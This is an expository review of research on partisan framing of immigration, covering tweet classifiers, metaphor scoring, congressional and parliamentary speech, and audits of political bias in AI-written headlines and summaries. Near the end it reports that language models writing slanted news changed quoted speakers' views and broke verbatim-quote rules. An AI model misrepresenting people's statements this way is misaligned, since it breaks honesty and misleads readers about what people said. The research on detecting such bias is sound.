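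Liberals favoured every hero and victim frame, and conservatives favoured every threat frame, but the size of the difference varied. The jobs threat leaned only slightly conservative, which makes sense given its history. Benson's timeline includes United Farm Workers pickets in the early 1970s against Mexican "strikebreakers", and the main American labour federation supported penalties for employers of illegal immigrants until 2000. An auditor who counted the jobs threat as a purely right-wing frame would misread an answer that sided with a union.

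Liberals also wrote more often about particular people or events, while conservatives wrote more often about immigration in general terms. A chatbot that illustrates its answers with one family's story is using the style more common among liberals, whatever the story is about.

Country also made a large difference. The odds of the public order threat frame were a quarter as high in British tweets as in American ones, while the odds of the hero worker frame were 3.6 times as high. The jobs threat frame was also more common in British tweets. If one user asks a chatbot about immigration in Britain and another asks about immigration in America, the answers could differ for reasons unrelated to the users' politics.

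### How an issue-generic frame hides the split

The issue-generic frame "cultural identity" covers social norms, customs and integration. It leaned only slightly liberal, with an odds multiplier of 0.91. Two issue-specific frames on the same subject leaned more strongly, in opposite directions. The frame of immigrants enriching society with their differences leaned liberal (0.59), and the frame of their culture threatening national unity leaned conservative (1.61).

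Suppose, for example, that out of 100 liberal tweets, 10 praise diversity and another 2 express fear for national unity. Out of 100 conservative tweets, 3 praise diversity and another 8 express fear for national unity. An issue-generic count gives 12 liberal and 11 conservative tweets about cultural identity, which looks like near agreement.

The issue-generic economic frame shows a similar pattern. Its multiplier was 1.05, between 0.72 for the hero worker frame and 1.10 for the jobs threat frame. "Crime and punishment" looks only mildly conservative at 1.19, although the multipliers for the threat to public order (1.66) and discrimination against immigrants (0.62) are far apart.

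Some issue-generic frames do show a partisan lean. "Morality and ethics" had a multiplier of 0.66, a stronger liberal lean than the hero worker frame. Issue-generic frames obscure partisanship mainly when both sides use them for opposite purposes.

The cultural example is not very reliable, because the classifier was poor at detecting the national cohesion threat, with an F1 of 0.38 on 11 test cases. Random mistakes would make the measured split between liberals and conservatives smaller than the real one. But if the classifier tended to mistake general hostility to immigration for a threat frame, it would exaggerate the split. It made at least one such error, when it assigned the public order threat frame to a tweet that read "Stop immigration" and gave no reason.

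The direction of the result is still credible because it fits Van Leuven and colleagues' hand coding of Flemish politicians, but the exact multipliers are less credible.

### Errors that can favour one side

Mendelsohn and colleagues read a random sample of 200 tweets with at least one incorrect frame and described five common kinds of error.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| The classifier's label is also plausible | A tweet argues that many British people would fail the criteria for immigrants; the classifier sees a policy frame |
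| It infers a frame that the text does not state | "Stop immigration" becomes a threat to public order |
| It lacks background knowledge | It misses the political frame in a tweet addressed to Eric Trump about taxes |
| It relies on words that usually go with another frame | It misses the victims in a tweet about shootings, murders and assaults against migrants in Italy |
| It cannot tell whom a pronoun refers to | "You" in a tweet about translating for immigrant parents could mean the author or people in general |

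The Italian example is the most worrying for an audit of partisan asymmetry. The classifier had learned to associate words for violence with violent immigrants, so it had trouble when immigrants were the victims. The researchers do not report how often this error occurs, but it could have a large effect in answers about refugees, who often flee violence and sometimes face more of it on arrival.

The detailed scores also suggest an imbalance. In two test sets of 450 tweets, the classifier found 68% and 75% of the public order threat frames, but 57% and 68% of the discrimination frames and 66% and 49% of the humanitarian ones. If a chatbot gave 100 answers describing immigrants as a threat to public order and 100 describing discrimination against them, the classifier would detect 68 of the first and 57 of the second at the lower rates, before counting false alarms, and the balanced chatbot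 would appear to lean right.

The classifier also had higher F1 scores on tweets by conservatives than on tweets by liberals, for both issue-generic and issue-specific frames, even though its training data contained fewer conservative tweets (334) than liberal ones (385). Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that conservatives write about immigration more consistently. That may be true, but F1 also tends to be higher for common frames, and conservatives more often used the public order threat, the issue-specific frame that the classifier detected best.

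Either way, a single accuracy score for the whole data set would hide the gap. Before an auditor compares answers to liberal and conservative users, people need to check a sample from each group separately. The auditor can also use those checks to correct the counts for unequal accuracy.

### Floods, vermin and armies

A single metaphor can suggest a frame. Someone who writes that immigrants are "flooding in" presents them as a force to hold back, without having to argue that they do any harm. In *When People are Floods*, Mendelsohn and Budak (2025) measured seven such metaphors in 400,000 American tweets from the same collection: immigrants as animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities or an army. The researchers call these metaphors dehumanizing because they compare people to animals, objects or destructive forces.

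Their method needs no labelled training data. It gives each tweet a score for each metaphor in three steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, lists the metaphorical words and matches them to one of the seven concepts. The word score is the number of matches divided by the natural logarithm of the tweet's length in words plus one. One water metaphor in a six-word tweet gives 1 ÷ ln(7), or 0.51.
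2. A second program converts the tweet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for short sentences such as "They flood in". The more similar the numbers, the higher the second score. The researchers used sentences because the word *water* alone would also match tweets about migrants who literally cross the sea.
3. The two scores are added together.

The second step can detect a comparison that no single word expresses. It can also give a score above zero to a tweet that contains no metaphor.

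To test the method, the researchers paid people online to judge 1,600 tweets, collecting about eight judgments per tweet. They picked tweets across a range of scores from an earlier model so that rare metaphors would be well represented. Agreement between the judges (alpha) was only 0.32, compared with 0.67 when the two researchers coded 80 tweets themselves. The researchers argue that people naturally differ in what they hear as a metaphor, so they used the share of judges who saw one instead of forcing a yes-or-no label. This is sensible, but it makes the result depend on who the judges are. Of the 617 judges, 53% were liberal and 16% conservative.

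The main accuracy measure was the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random metaphorical tweet above a random non-metaphorical one. Guessing gives 0.5. When a tweet was counted as metaphorical if at least 30% of its judges said so, the AUC was 0.73 overall, 0.89 for water and 0.65 for physical pressure. The second step improved the AUC. However, GPT-4o's word score alone correlated slightly better with the judges' scores than the full method did, though the difference was not statistically significant.

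Conservatives scored higher on all seven metaphors, which is consistent with Republicans using such metaphors more in congressional speeches. The differences were small. The average gap for water was 0.017, or about one extra metaphor in every twenty tweets of 20 words. The gap for war was also 0.017, but war scores varied more from tweet to tweet, so water was the more partisan metaphor relative to the variation in its scores.

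More extreme conservatives used each of the seven metaphors more often than moderate conservatives did. More extreme liberals used fewer water and commodity metaphors than moderate liberals, but more comparisons with animals, vermin and parasites.

The tweets themselves help explain this seemingly odd result. Mendelsohn and Budak looked at the 25 liberal tweets with the highest scores for each metaphor. Some liberals used the metaphors sincerely, for example to praise the latest "wave" of immigrants. Others sympathised with people whom the authorities hunted and caged "like animals". Some condemned conservative politicians by quoting their talk of an "infestation", and others turned the insult on their opponents, including one who called Melania Trump, herself an immigrant, a tick.

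Mendelsohn and Budak argue that even critical uses of a metaphor may reinforce the comparison it makes. Experiments on such metaphors have had mixed results. In one they cite, animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration. In another, animal and war metaphors reduced support for anti-immigration policies, perhaps because readers noticed how extreme the language was.

Quotation is likely to be the biggest difficulty for a chatbot audit. An answer that covers both sides of the debate may well mention that some politicians call immigration an invasion, and it would get a high war score even if the next sentence rejected the term. Coders should record whose metaphor it is and whether the answer endorses it, and count only endorsed metaphors as the chatbot's own.

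## Immigration speech in the US Congress and the UK Parliament

Ordinary liberals and conservatives favour different immigration frames on Twitter. But an auditor needs evidence from the parties themselves to call a frame Republican or Labour. Speeches by party members in the legislature are a good source. The transcripts usually name the speaker, and many go back more than a century.

### Two hundred thousand speeches in Congress

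In *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, Card, Chang and colleagues (2022) searched 17 million congressional speeches from 1880 to 2020 and found about 200,000 on immigration. They also analysed presidents' statements on immigration.

Only about 1% of the speeches concern immigration, so the researchers used keywords to choose 7,626 passages for hand coding. Five research assistants marked whether the passages were about immigration (3,643 were) and, if so, whether they were for immigration, against it or neutral. "For" meant valuing immigrants and wanting fewer restrictions, so the label combines a frame with a stance.

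Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for relevance but only 0.48 for tone. The researchers trained classifiers on these labels, using the same language model (RoBERTa) that Mendelsohn and colleagues used for tweets, and applied them to the whole record. Accuracy was about 90% for relevance and 65% for tone. They then calculated each party's average:

tone = % of speeches for immigration − % of speeches against it

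An accuracy of 65% is too low for judging a single speech. It affects averages less, because most of the mistakes confused a neutral speech with one of the two sides, not one side with the other. Suppose the true tone is +50 for one party and −30 for the other. If the classifier's only mistake is to label a quarter of all non-neutral speeches neutral, the measured tones will be +37.5 and −22.5, which shrinks the gap from 80 points to 60 but doesn't reverse it.

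### When Democrats and Republicans diverged

Until about 1940, Congress was negative about immigration, and the two parties used almost the same frames. Both parties' tone improved from the Second World War until the late 1960s. A lasting gap between the parties opened in the late 1970s and grew steadily, but Republican speeches stayed neutral or positive on average until the early 1990s.

By 2020, when the data end, the gap between the parties was larger than ever. Democrats had never been so positive about immigration, and Republicans were about as negative as the average member of Congress during the 1920s, when the country introduced strict immigration quotas.

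Since the late 1970s, the gap in tone between speeches that mention Mexican immigrants and those that mention Italian immigrants has been roughly as large as the recent gap between Republicans and Democrats.

A party's tone on immigration also depends on who is speaking. Modern presidents of both parties, including Ronald Reagan, were mostly more positive than the average member of Congress. Donald Trump was the first modern president to be more negative than the average member of his own party.

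### Fourteen word lists

Card and colleagues measured frames by finding words that speakers used more often about immigrants than about people in general. Each researcher independently decided which of 14 frames each word belonged to, and they used the majority's choice. They then compared how often each party used each frame's words.

Over the past two decades, Republicans more often used the word lists for crime, legality, threats, deficiency and a "flood" or "tide" of immigrants, while Democrats more often used those for family, victims, contributions and culture. Both parties used the economics list equally. Leaving out any single word made little difference to these results.

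These word lists, like Yu and Fliethmann's, can confuse victims of immigrants with immigrants who are victims. But frames measured on Twitter with a trained classifier show the same broad split, so the word lists alone are unlikely to have produced it.

The crime, labour and legality frames appeared far more often in sentences about Mexican immigrants than in sentences about European immigrants. A century earlier, the same three frames distinguished speech about Chinese immigrants from speech about Europeans. If an audit's questions cover only Mexican immigrants, a "Republican" mix of frames in the model's answers could therefore partly reflect how American politicians in general talk about Mexicans.

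### Metaphors between the lines

A speaker can compare immigrants to animals without naming an animal. The researchers looked for such implicit metaphors with BERT, a language model that guesses missing words. They deleted the mention of immigrants from a sentence, leaving something like "the tendency of ___ to flock together", and had BERT estimate how likely each word was to fill the gap. The score for a metaphor is the sum over all the words in its category:

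animal score = P(*animals*) + P(*cattle*) + P(*sheep*) + ...

If BERT gives *cattle* a probability of 4%, *sheep* 3% and all other animal words together 2%, the sentence scores 0.09 for animals. The researchers did the same for cargo, disease, floods or tides, machines and vermin, and compared the two parties' average scores. Over the past two decades, Republicans scored significantly higher overall and in most categories.

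As a check, three of the researchers judged whether an animal word could plausibly fill the gap in a sample of sentences. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.59, and their ratings correlated strongly with the model's probabilities (0.73). This is good evidence that the method detects sentences that sound as if they were about animals, but weaker evidence of contempt. One high-scoring sentence describes the "herding" of people into stockades, and a speaker could use that word to condemn the practice.

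### British debates, labelled by open-weight models

*Framing Migration*, by Vahid Ghafouri and colleagues, covers the British Parliament. They collected 118,603 statements from the official record that contained words such as *refugee*, *asylum* or *immigration*, and 153,523 from Congress for comparison. The collection starts in 1800, but they traced trends only from 1950 to July 2025 because earlier statements were sparse.

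No one had to label training examples. The researchers wrote instructions for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model (one that anyone can download and run), which worked through the statements in stages:

1. It removed statements that were not about migration to the country in question. A British speech about Palestinians moving to Egypt, for example, did not count.
2. It labelled the rest as solidarity (support or compassion for migrants), anti-solidarity (opposition, exclusion or restriction), mixed or none.
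3. It reread the mixed statements and decided which side the speaker was really on.
4. It assigned frames from a fixed list.

The third stage made a large difference in Britain, where mixed statements were much more common than in America. In one 1968 statement, an MP wanted a fair deal for immigrants already in the country, but also a limit on how many of their dependants could follow. The model first classified this as mixed and then as anti-solidarity, as it did with most mixed statements.

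The researchers argue that British politicians avoid open hostility and present restriction as fairness. That is plausible, but their instructions to the model may have contributed to the result. They told it to count a restrictive aim as anti-solidarity even if the speaker presented it as beneficial, but gave no matching instruction for harsh words with a generous aim. This could make British speech look more negative relative to American speech, so the trend within Britain is more reliable than the comparison between the countries.

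### Building and checking the list of frames

The first list had 24 frames, based on Mendelsohn and colleagues' codebook and suggestions from GPT-4o. A smaller open-weight model, Mistral-7B, applied it to the statements and could propose new frames. Experts then merged and edited the proposals into a final list of 61. The researchers went through this process only once and acknowledge that rare or subtle frames may be missing.

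The final list of frames is longer than the initial one but less precise in some places. It combines "cultural threat" and "cultural enrichment", which were initially separate, into the single label "cultural enrichment/threat". Another label, "migrants' impact on housing", covers both good and bad effects. The researchers partly determined whether a frame was used positively or negatively by checking whether it occurred more often in solidarity or anti-solidarity statements. But statements had 3.4 frames on average, so a statement's overall stance may not fit every frame in it.

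To check the labels, two of the researchers each coded 100 random statements with the same instructions as the models. Agreement, measured as kappa, was as follows:

| Coders | All four stance labels | Solidarity or anti-solidarity only |
|---|---|---|
| Person A and person B | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Qwen and person A | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen and person B | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Qwen and Mistral | 0.49 | 0.93 |

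Qwen's labels matched person A's much more closely than person B's did. The model may be good at the task, or its labels may only reflect one person's idea of solidarity. The second column leaves out statements labelled mixed or none, which are the hardest cases. The test used the stance labels from before the rereading in stage 3, so it does not validate the final sorting of mixed statements.

One person judged 89% of the model's 342 frame labels correct, which gives its precision. Measuring its recall would require someone to list the frames in each statement independently.

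### Labour, the Conservatives and the low point of 2025

Ghafouri and colleagues calculated net tone much as the American study did, subtracting anti-solidarity statements from solidarity statements and dividing by the total. Labour was consistently more supportive than the Conservatives, but both parties became more negative in recent years, and 2025 was the most negative year in the series. The researchers connect this shift with the rise of Reform UK, a right-wing party that threatens both.

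In the UK Parliament, illegal immigration and border control were the most prominent frames throughout, and they became even more common in the 2020s, especially among Conservatives. Labour invoked migrants' human rights more often, in up to about 15% of its statements in recent decades, and referred less and less to national law. Its attention to racial discrimination peaked in the 1980s and then declined.

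According to the study's summary, integration frames such as social integration have declined, but in the results by party they are fairly stable at 5% to 10%. The evidence is stronger for the increase in talk of border control than for the decline in integration frames.

The tones of the two British parties also tended to move together from year to year, with a correlation of 0.45, compared with −0.11 for the American parties. The correlation does not measure how far apart the parties were, because two parties with opposite tones could still have a high correlation if they became harsher in the same years.

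*A Century of Immigration Rhetoric in the UK Parliament*, a separate analysis of the House of Commons, supports the main result. It also found that Labour has been more positive since the early 1960s and that all major parties have become more negative over the past 15 years. It found Conservative and Reform MPs more negative than at any time since 1923. But it found that the gap between the parties widened in the early 1980s rather than staying constant.

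### Party speech as a yardstick for chatbots

Party speech has already served as the standard in an audit. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, took the 1,000 two-word terms most typical of each American party in congressional speech from 2010 to 2022. "Illegal immigrants" and "southern border" were Republican terms, for example. He had language models write about policy and public figures, and compared how often they used the terms with how often each party did:

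score = distance from Democratic usage − distance from Republican usage

All 20 chatbots in the study had negative scores, which means that they write more like Democrats. The chatbots include GPT-4o and other models that are now old. The method also works reasonably well on newspapers, where its scores correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of political bias.

However, the score combines immigration with many other subjects. It also measures vocabulary rather than frames, so an answer that defended "illegal immigrants" against an accusation would still use a Republican term. Rozado also dropped terms that were rare in the *New York Times*, which could remove more of one party's vocabulary than the other's. He notes that Republican terms may be less common in everyday language.

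Votes are another possible basis for comparison. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares how models would vote with how parties voted. This avoids arguments over wording, but it records only stance.

These benchmarks all depend on the parliament and the period. In the invented example below, the same chatbot has a net tone of +10 each time.

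| Reference | Left party | Right party | Midpoint | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, 1965 | +45 | +35 | +40 | More negative than both parties |
| Country A, 2020 | +50 | −30 | +10 | Exactly in the middle |
| Country B, 2025 | −5 | −45 | −25 | More positive than both parties |

The first two rows resemble the American change from agreement to polarization, and the third resembles a country where both parties have turned against immigration. An auditor who used only the second row would call the chatbot balanced. If the parties became harsher on immigration the following year, the chatbot would appear to move left even if its answers stayed the same.

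Measurements of how parties talk about migrants can go out of date quickly, as they did in Germany. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) used similar solidarity labels. From 2009 to 2015, most statements about migrants by the centre-right CDU/CSU expressed solidarity. By 2025, the party presented migrants as outsiders to exclude in 33% of its frames and as undeserving of help in another 24%. Since 2019, anti-solidarity has exceeded solidarity in the parliament as a whole, for the first time since the Second World War.

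The far-right AfD made 53.3% of the anti-solidarity statements from 2009 to 2025, although it was one of the smaller parties and entered parliament only in 2017. A simple average of all speeches would therefore give more weight to parties that talk more about migration. Analyzing each party's frames separately avoids this.

Holding office can also change how a party frames immigration. Labour tended to emphasise border control more when it was in government, and its use of this frame peaked in the 2000s, when its ministers faced record asylum claims. A reference period of several years that includes both government and opposition would be fairer to a party than a single year, but it would reflect real changes more slowly. The speeches should also be about the same groups of newcomers as the audit's questions, because nationality mattered so much in Congress.

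A language model used to label the speeches can introduce its own bias. In the German study, two of the models overestimated the amount of anti-solidarity in speeches by the Greens and the Left party. One sometimes labelled criticism of anti-migrant rhetoric as anti-migrant rhetoric. Kostikova and colleagues greatly reduced this error with a statistical correction based on passages that people had labelled.

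*Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) found, across 37 languages, that models predict the wording of far-right and nationalist parties less well than that of social democrats, and that they translate text from less predictable parties less well. Models may therefore also mislabel frames in far-right speech, though these results do not prove it. An auditor should have people check a sample from every party, in the original language, before using the models' labels as a standard for chatbots.

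## Headlines and summaries written by language models

Party speeches show which immigration frames each side prefers, so an auditor can look for those frames in text that language models write. Several early audits used news headlines and articles, which models can produce in bulk. But a model that writes headlines follows news conventions, and border closures and court rulings are normal subjects for news. An auditor can easily mistake those conventions for a political position.

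### A thousand headlines per topic

Bang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral that are now far behind current models. Each model wrote 1,000 headlines on each of 14 topics. The researchers asked only for ten news headlines about the topic and repeated the request until they had enough. Four topics were political events, such as the war in Ukraine, and the researchers scored stance only on the other ten, which included immigration.

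They measured stance by comparing each model's headlines with more headlines from the same model:

1. The model wrote two extra sets, one of "Pro-immigration" headlines and one of "Anti-immigration" headlines.
2. A program called Sentence-BERT converted every headline into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. For each ordinary headline, the researchers found the most similar headline in the pro set and the most similar one in the anti set.
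4. They averaged the similarities and subtracted one average from the other.

stance score = average similarity to nearest pro headline − average similarity to nearest anti headline

A positive score counts as support and a negative score as opposition. The paper multiplies the scores by 100, so a score of 14 means a difference of 0.14 in similarity. A model counts as neutral only if the difference is not statistically significant. With 1,000 headlines per topic, even small differences can be significant, which helps explain why only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and topic were neutral.

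The researchers also measured framing in three ways. GPT-3.5 labeled each headline with one or more of 15 issue-generic frames, which don't separate crimes by immigrants from crimes against them. A second program picked out the names of people, places and organisations, and a third rated each headline as positive, negative or neutral about the most frequent names. Like the tallies that Entman criticized, these ratings can make a sympathetic victim frame look negative. On immigration, the US was the most frequent name for most models, and Donald Trump was among the ten most frequent for all but two.

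### Did the models oppose immigration?

Llama 2 13B "opposed" immigration with a score of 14, and Falcon 40B also came out as conservative on the issue. This was surprising because the models generally leaned liberal on gun control, same-sex marriage, public education and healthcare. Bang and colleagues list conservatism on immigration among their main findings, but also report that the models' positions on it varied widely.

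Scoring can misclassify a neutral headline as opposition. In this invented example, a model writes "Senate Votes on New Limits for Refugees". The closest pro headline, "Senate Should Welcome More Refugees", has a similarity of 0.60. The closest anti headline, "Senate Must Set Limits for Refugees", has a similarity of 0.74. The difference is −0.14, which counts as opposition with a score of 14, even though the model's headline takes no side. It is closer to the anti headline because both mention limits.

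Something similar seems to have happened with same-sex marriage. Headlines from Llama 2 13B scored 23 for support, while those from the smaller Llama 2 7B scored 3.3. Bang and colleagues explain the gap by pointing out that 32% of the larger model's headlines on the topic concerned legalisation, compared with 15% of the smaller model's. One of these headlines, "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States", states a fact. If news of legalisation counts as support for same-sex marriage, news of a border restriction may count as opposition to immigration. Trump's prominence suggests that the models wrote many headlines about such restrictions.

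The comparison sets may also introduce error, because the method assumes that the pro and anti headlines are equally extreme. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. A model's pro headlines might read like slogans ("Immigrants Make Us Stronger") while its anti headlines read like ordinary news ("Border Towns Struggle With Record Arrivals"). Ordinary news headlines would then be closer to the anti set regardless of the model's leaning. Each model also has its own comparison sets, so a score of 14 for one model and 7 for another does not necessarily mean that the first is twice as opposed.

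Similarity of meaning is a questionable basis for judging stance, since arguments for and against the same claim share a subject and much of their vocabulary. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) tests whether embedding models can find arguments on a requested side. It classes arguments on the opposite side of the same claim as "hard negatives", the wrong answers that most resemble right ones.

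A simple check would be to score real news agency headlines in the same way. If they also score as opposed to immigration, the score reflects the genre. The researchers could also ask the same models for another kind of text. Bang and colleagues limit their conclusions to headlines and mention that the bias might differ in book titles, for example. Without such a check, the finding is weak evidence that any of these models had a position against immigration.

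Changing the task can change the measured bias a great deal. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) first asked seven models to choose between left-wing and right-wing statements on 31 topics, including immigration. GPT-4o chose the left-wing statement 98% of the time. They then had the models write news articles from sets of quotations that represented both sides equally over the whole experiment. Of GPT-4o's articles, 49% leaned left and 47% leaned right.

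### Comparing a summary with its source

When a researcher gives a model an article to summarize or headline, the article fixes the events, whereas a model writing without one chooses both the events and how to present them. A summary of a report about a shipwreck will mention victims because the report does, and the researcher can check what the model added, dropped or changed. Human-written text about the same events can serve as a baseline. For example, *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News* (Trhlik and Stenetorp, 2024) uses a dataset built around 2,100 human-written articles to study political bias in generated news.

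Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, used BBC articles that already had one-sentence summaries written by people. They collected 15,499 summaries of them from 27 systems, ranging from small, older models to GPT-4 and Claude. A summary counted as framed if it pushed one interpretation of the event, for example by assigning blame or using loaded words. In one case, the human summary reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary described a "growing scandal".

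Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in framing analysis also labelled 320 summaries, consulting a second expert on doubtful cases. Agreement between the experts and the majority vote (kappa) was 0.616. The experts found a frame in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had called framed, and in 16.3% of those that the models had called not framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these percentages to correct the totals:

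framing rate = 0.778 × share called framed + 0.163 × share called not framed

If the models label 70% of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is 0.778 × 70% + 0.163 × 30%, or about 59%. The correction may make systems look more alike than they are, because it puts every system's rate between 16.3% (if no summaries are labeled as framed) and 77.8% (if all are).

Many of the larger models had higher framing rates than the human writers at the BBC. The human rate was about 53% for political news but only 31% for health and science. Nearly all of the most capable models exceeded 53% on political news. A model's rate needs to be compared with the human rate on the same topic, because 55% would be only slightly above the human rate for politics but far above it for health.

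Further training on the BBC summaries lowered a model's framing rate by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points. This is more evidence that genre matters, because these models had learned the style of the human baseline. Small models often had lower framing rates than the human baseline, but Pastorino and Moosavi attribute this partly to poor writing, since a garbled summary may not express any frame clearly.

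The benchmark has two large gaps for a partisan audit. It has no immigration category, and it records whether a summary has a frame but not which frame it has. If a model turned every victim frame into a threat frame, its framing rate would stay the same.

*When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay et al., 2025) examined the political direction of model summaries, using 20,344 news articles on five issues, including immigration. It found a consistent pro-Democratic trend in several well-known models. The differences were largest on gun control, at up to 9.49%, and healthcare, at up to 6.14%. These results do not support the idea that language models are generally conservative on immigration.

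### Headlines about Haitians in Springfield

The most detailed immigration case concerns Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) collected 14 articles about the claim, from outlets ranging from Fox News to *The Guardian* and *The Haitian Times*, and had five models write headlines for them. The study varied the request in 12 ways, for example by asking for a "clear, unbiased" headline or one in the style of the Associated Press.

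The main measure was whether the headline corrected the claim. A correction could be explicit, calling the claim false, or implicit, casting doubt on it, for instance by reporting that Ohio leaders deny it.

| Model | Explicit correction | Implicit correction | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% |
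| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% |

Two of the researchers hand-coded 120 of the generated headlines and the 14 originals, and agreed well (kappa averaged 0.802). A keyword program then labelled the rest. It matched the human labels only 78.6% of the time, so the one-point difference between Claude and GPT-4o in the last column is too small to interpret. The gap between those two models and Llama is more likely to be real.

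On average, 18.5% of the generated headlines had no correction, compared with at least four of the 14 original headlines (29%). The models therefore seem to have corrected the claim somewhat more often than the newspapers' editors did, although 14 headlines are too few to be sure.

A missing correction is also not always a failure. One example from Raman and colleagues, "Findlay Mayor Says City Managing Growing Haitian Population Amid Springfield Controversy", doesn't repeat the claim about pets, but it does change the frame. The article evidently came from the *Toledo Blade*, whose own headline, "Findlay works to embrace immigrant community as Ohio becomes center of discussion", used a welcome frame. The model's headline presents the newcomers as something to manage, which is closer to the administrative burden frame in Verleyen and Beckers' codebook. A frame audit would detect this change,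 while a count of corrections groups the headline with those that spread the rumour.

The models also named Haitians much more often than the editors did. Only two of the 14 original headlines named them, and the share rose by 58 to 69 percentage points, depending on the model. The word *migrant* became slightly rarer. Raman and colleagues treat the more frequent naming of Haitians as a risk because it draws attention to the group's ethnicity. They are especially concerned about Claude, which named Haitians in 73% of the headlines it wrote without a correction. But Claude's rate across all its headlines was 68 points above the editors', or about 82%, so its uncorrected headlines seem to have named Haitians slightly less often than its others. The name can also be more accurate than *migrants*, since the false claim was about Haitians in particular.

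The researchers measured partisanship much as Bang and colleagues did. They used numerical representations of meaning to place each headline on a line between a typical left-leaning and a typical right-leaning headline about the event. The scores correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.759). The models significantly strengthened the original headline's lean in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Gemini strengthened it most often (5.8%) and Claude least often (0.5%).

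A partisanship score can miss a change in who speaks, as one of the rare reversals shows. The original *Columbus Dispatch* headline was "Springfield Haitians, other residents respond to being at center of immigration debate". The generated headline was "Trump's Unsubstantiated Claims About Haitian Immigrants Spark Controversy in Springfield". The new headline describes Trump's claims as unsubstantiated, but the Haitians now appear only as the subject of those claims and no longer as people responding. An audit of frames should record who speaks in a headline as well as which side it seems to favour.

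### Do summaries drift towards the centre?

A model's summary of a left- or right-leaning newspaper article might remove the lean. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, using American news articles already labelled left, centre or right. The models first guessed the labels of 12,000 articles, then summarised another 1,000 in four ways: faithfully, from the centre, from the left and from the right. Gemini 3 Pro labelled every summary.

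The next table shows how often the judge gave a summary the label that the prompt had asked for.

| Model | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 92.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 93.6% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 97.4% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 95.2% | 32.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 72.4% | 93.5% | 17.0% |

When a summary missed its target political leaning, the judge usually rated it centrist and rarely assigned it to the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues call this "center-collapse" and suggest that safety training may make models cautious.

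The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, could produce much of this pattern. It also chose the centre too often when it labelled the 12,000 full articles. Its kappa of 0.205 implies that it matched the existing label for only about 47% of them, when guessing would give 33%. For the faithful summaries, the match was between 38% and 44%. If the judge misses the lean of most full articles, a low match for the summaries is weak evidence that summarising changed the lean. The fairest comparison would use the same judge on the 1,000 source articles and on their summaries, and count only the change.

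The gap between left and right is more relevant to partisan asymmetry. For every model in the table, the judge recognised left-wing summaries more often than right-wing ones. The models may be worse at writing from the right, or the judge may require stronger language to label a summary right-wing. People of both parties would need to label a sample to settle this. Kennedy and colleagues also don't separate immigration from other subjects, and a right-leaning summary of an immigration article could rely on a threat frame, a legal argument or both.

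### Ten speakers with known views

Yoo and Shin used a more precise source than a whole article. For each topic, they gave the models ten short statements from invented people, each with a known left-wing or right-wing view. The mix ranged from nine left-wing statements and one right-wing to the reverse. The seven models, including GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, wrote 10,850 articles. Another copy of GPT-4o then judged which way each article leaned and whether it preserved each quoted person's original view.

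The models changed the speaker's side in 33% to 38% of quotations. On immigration, an article could present someone who wants tighter borders before the country admits more refugees as a supporter of admitting more. In the DeepSeek model's articles, 67% of these changes turned a right-wing speaker into a left-wing one. The share was between 52% and 56% for the other six models, and for two of them, including GPT-4o, it did not differ significantly from 50%.

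The instructions encouraged bias, which makes the finding less damning. They described the model as a reporter "who does not strive for neutral coverage" and allowed it to rewrite statements to fit its stance. But they also required direct quotes to be verbatim and paraphrases to be clearly marked, so the models did break a rule. Yoo and Shin argue that the prompt cannot explain the results because the models differed from one another, but a prompt can raise the rate of distortion in every model and still leave differences between them. The study is good evidence that these models misrepresented people when told to write slanted news, but it doesn't establish how often they do so in response to an ordinary request.

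The scoring also made neutral articles rare. A left-leaning headline counted −2 and a right-leaning one +2, and the article's overall narrative was scored the same way. Each faithful quotation from a left-wing speaker counted −1 and each from a right-wing speaker +1, while a quotation that changed sides counted 3 points in its new direction. Only articles with a total of zero were classed as neutral. An article with a neutral headline and narrative that faithfully quoted three people on the left and two on the right would score −1 and count as left-leaning. Even when the model had received five statements from each side, only 11% of articles were neutral on average, but many of the others may have been a point or two from zero.

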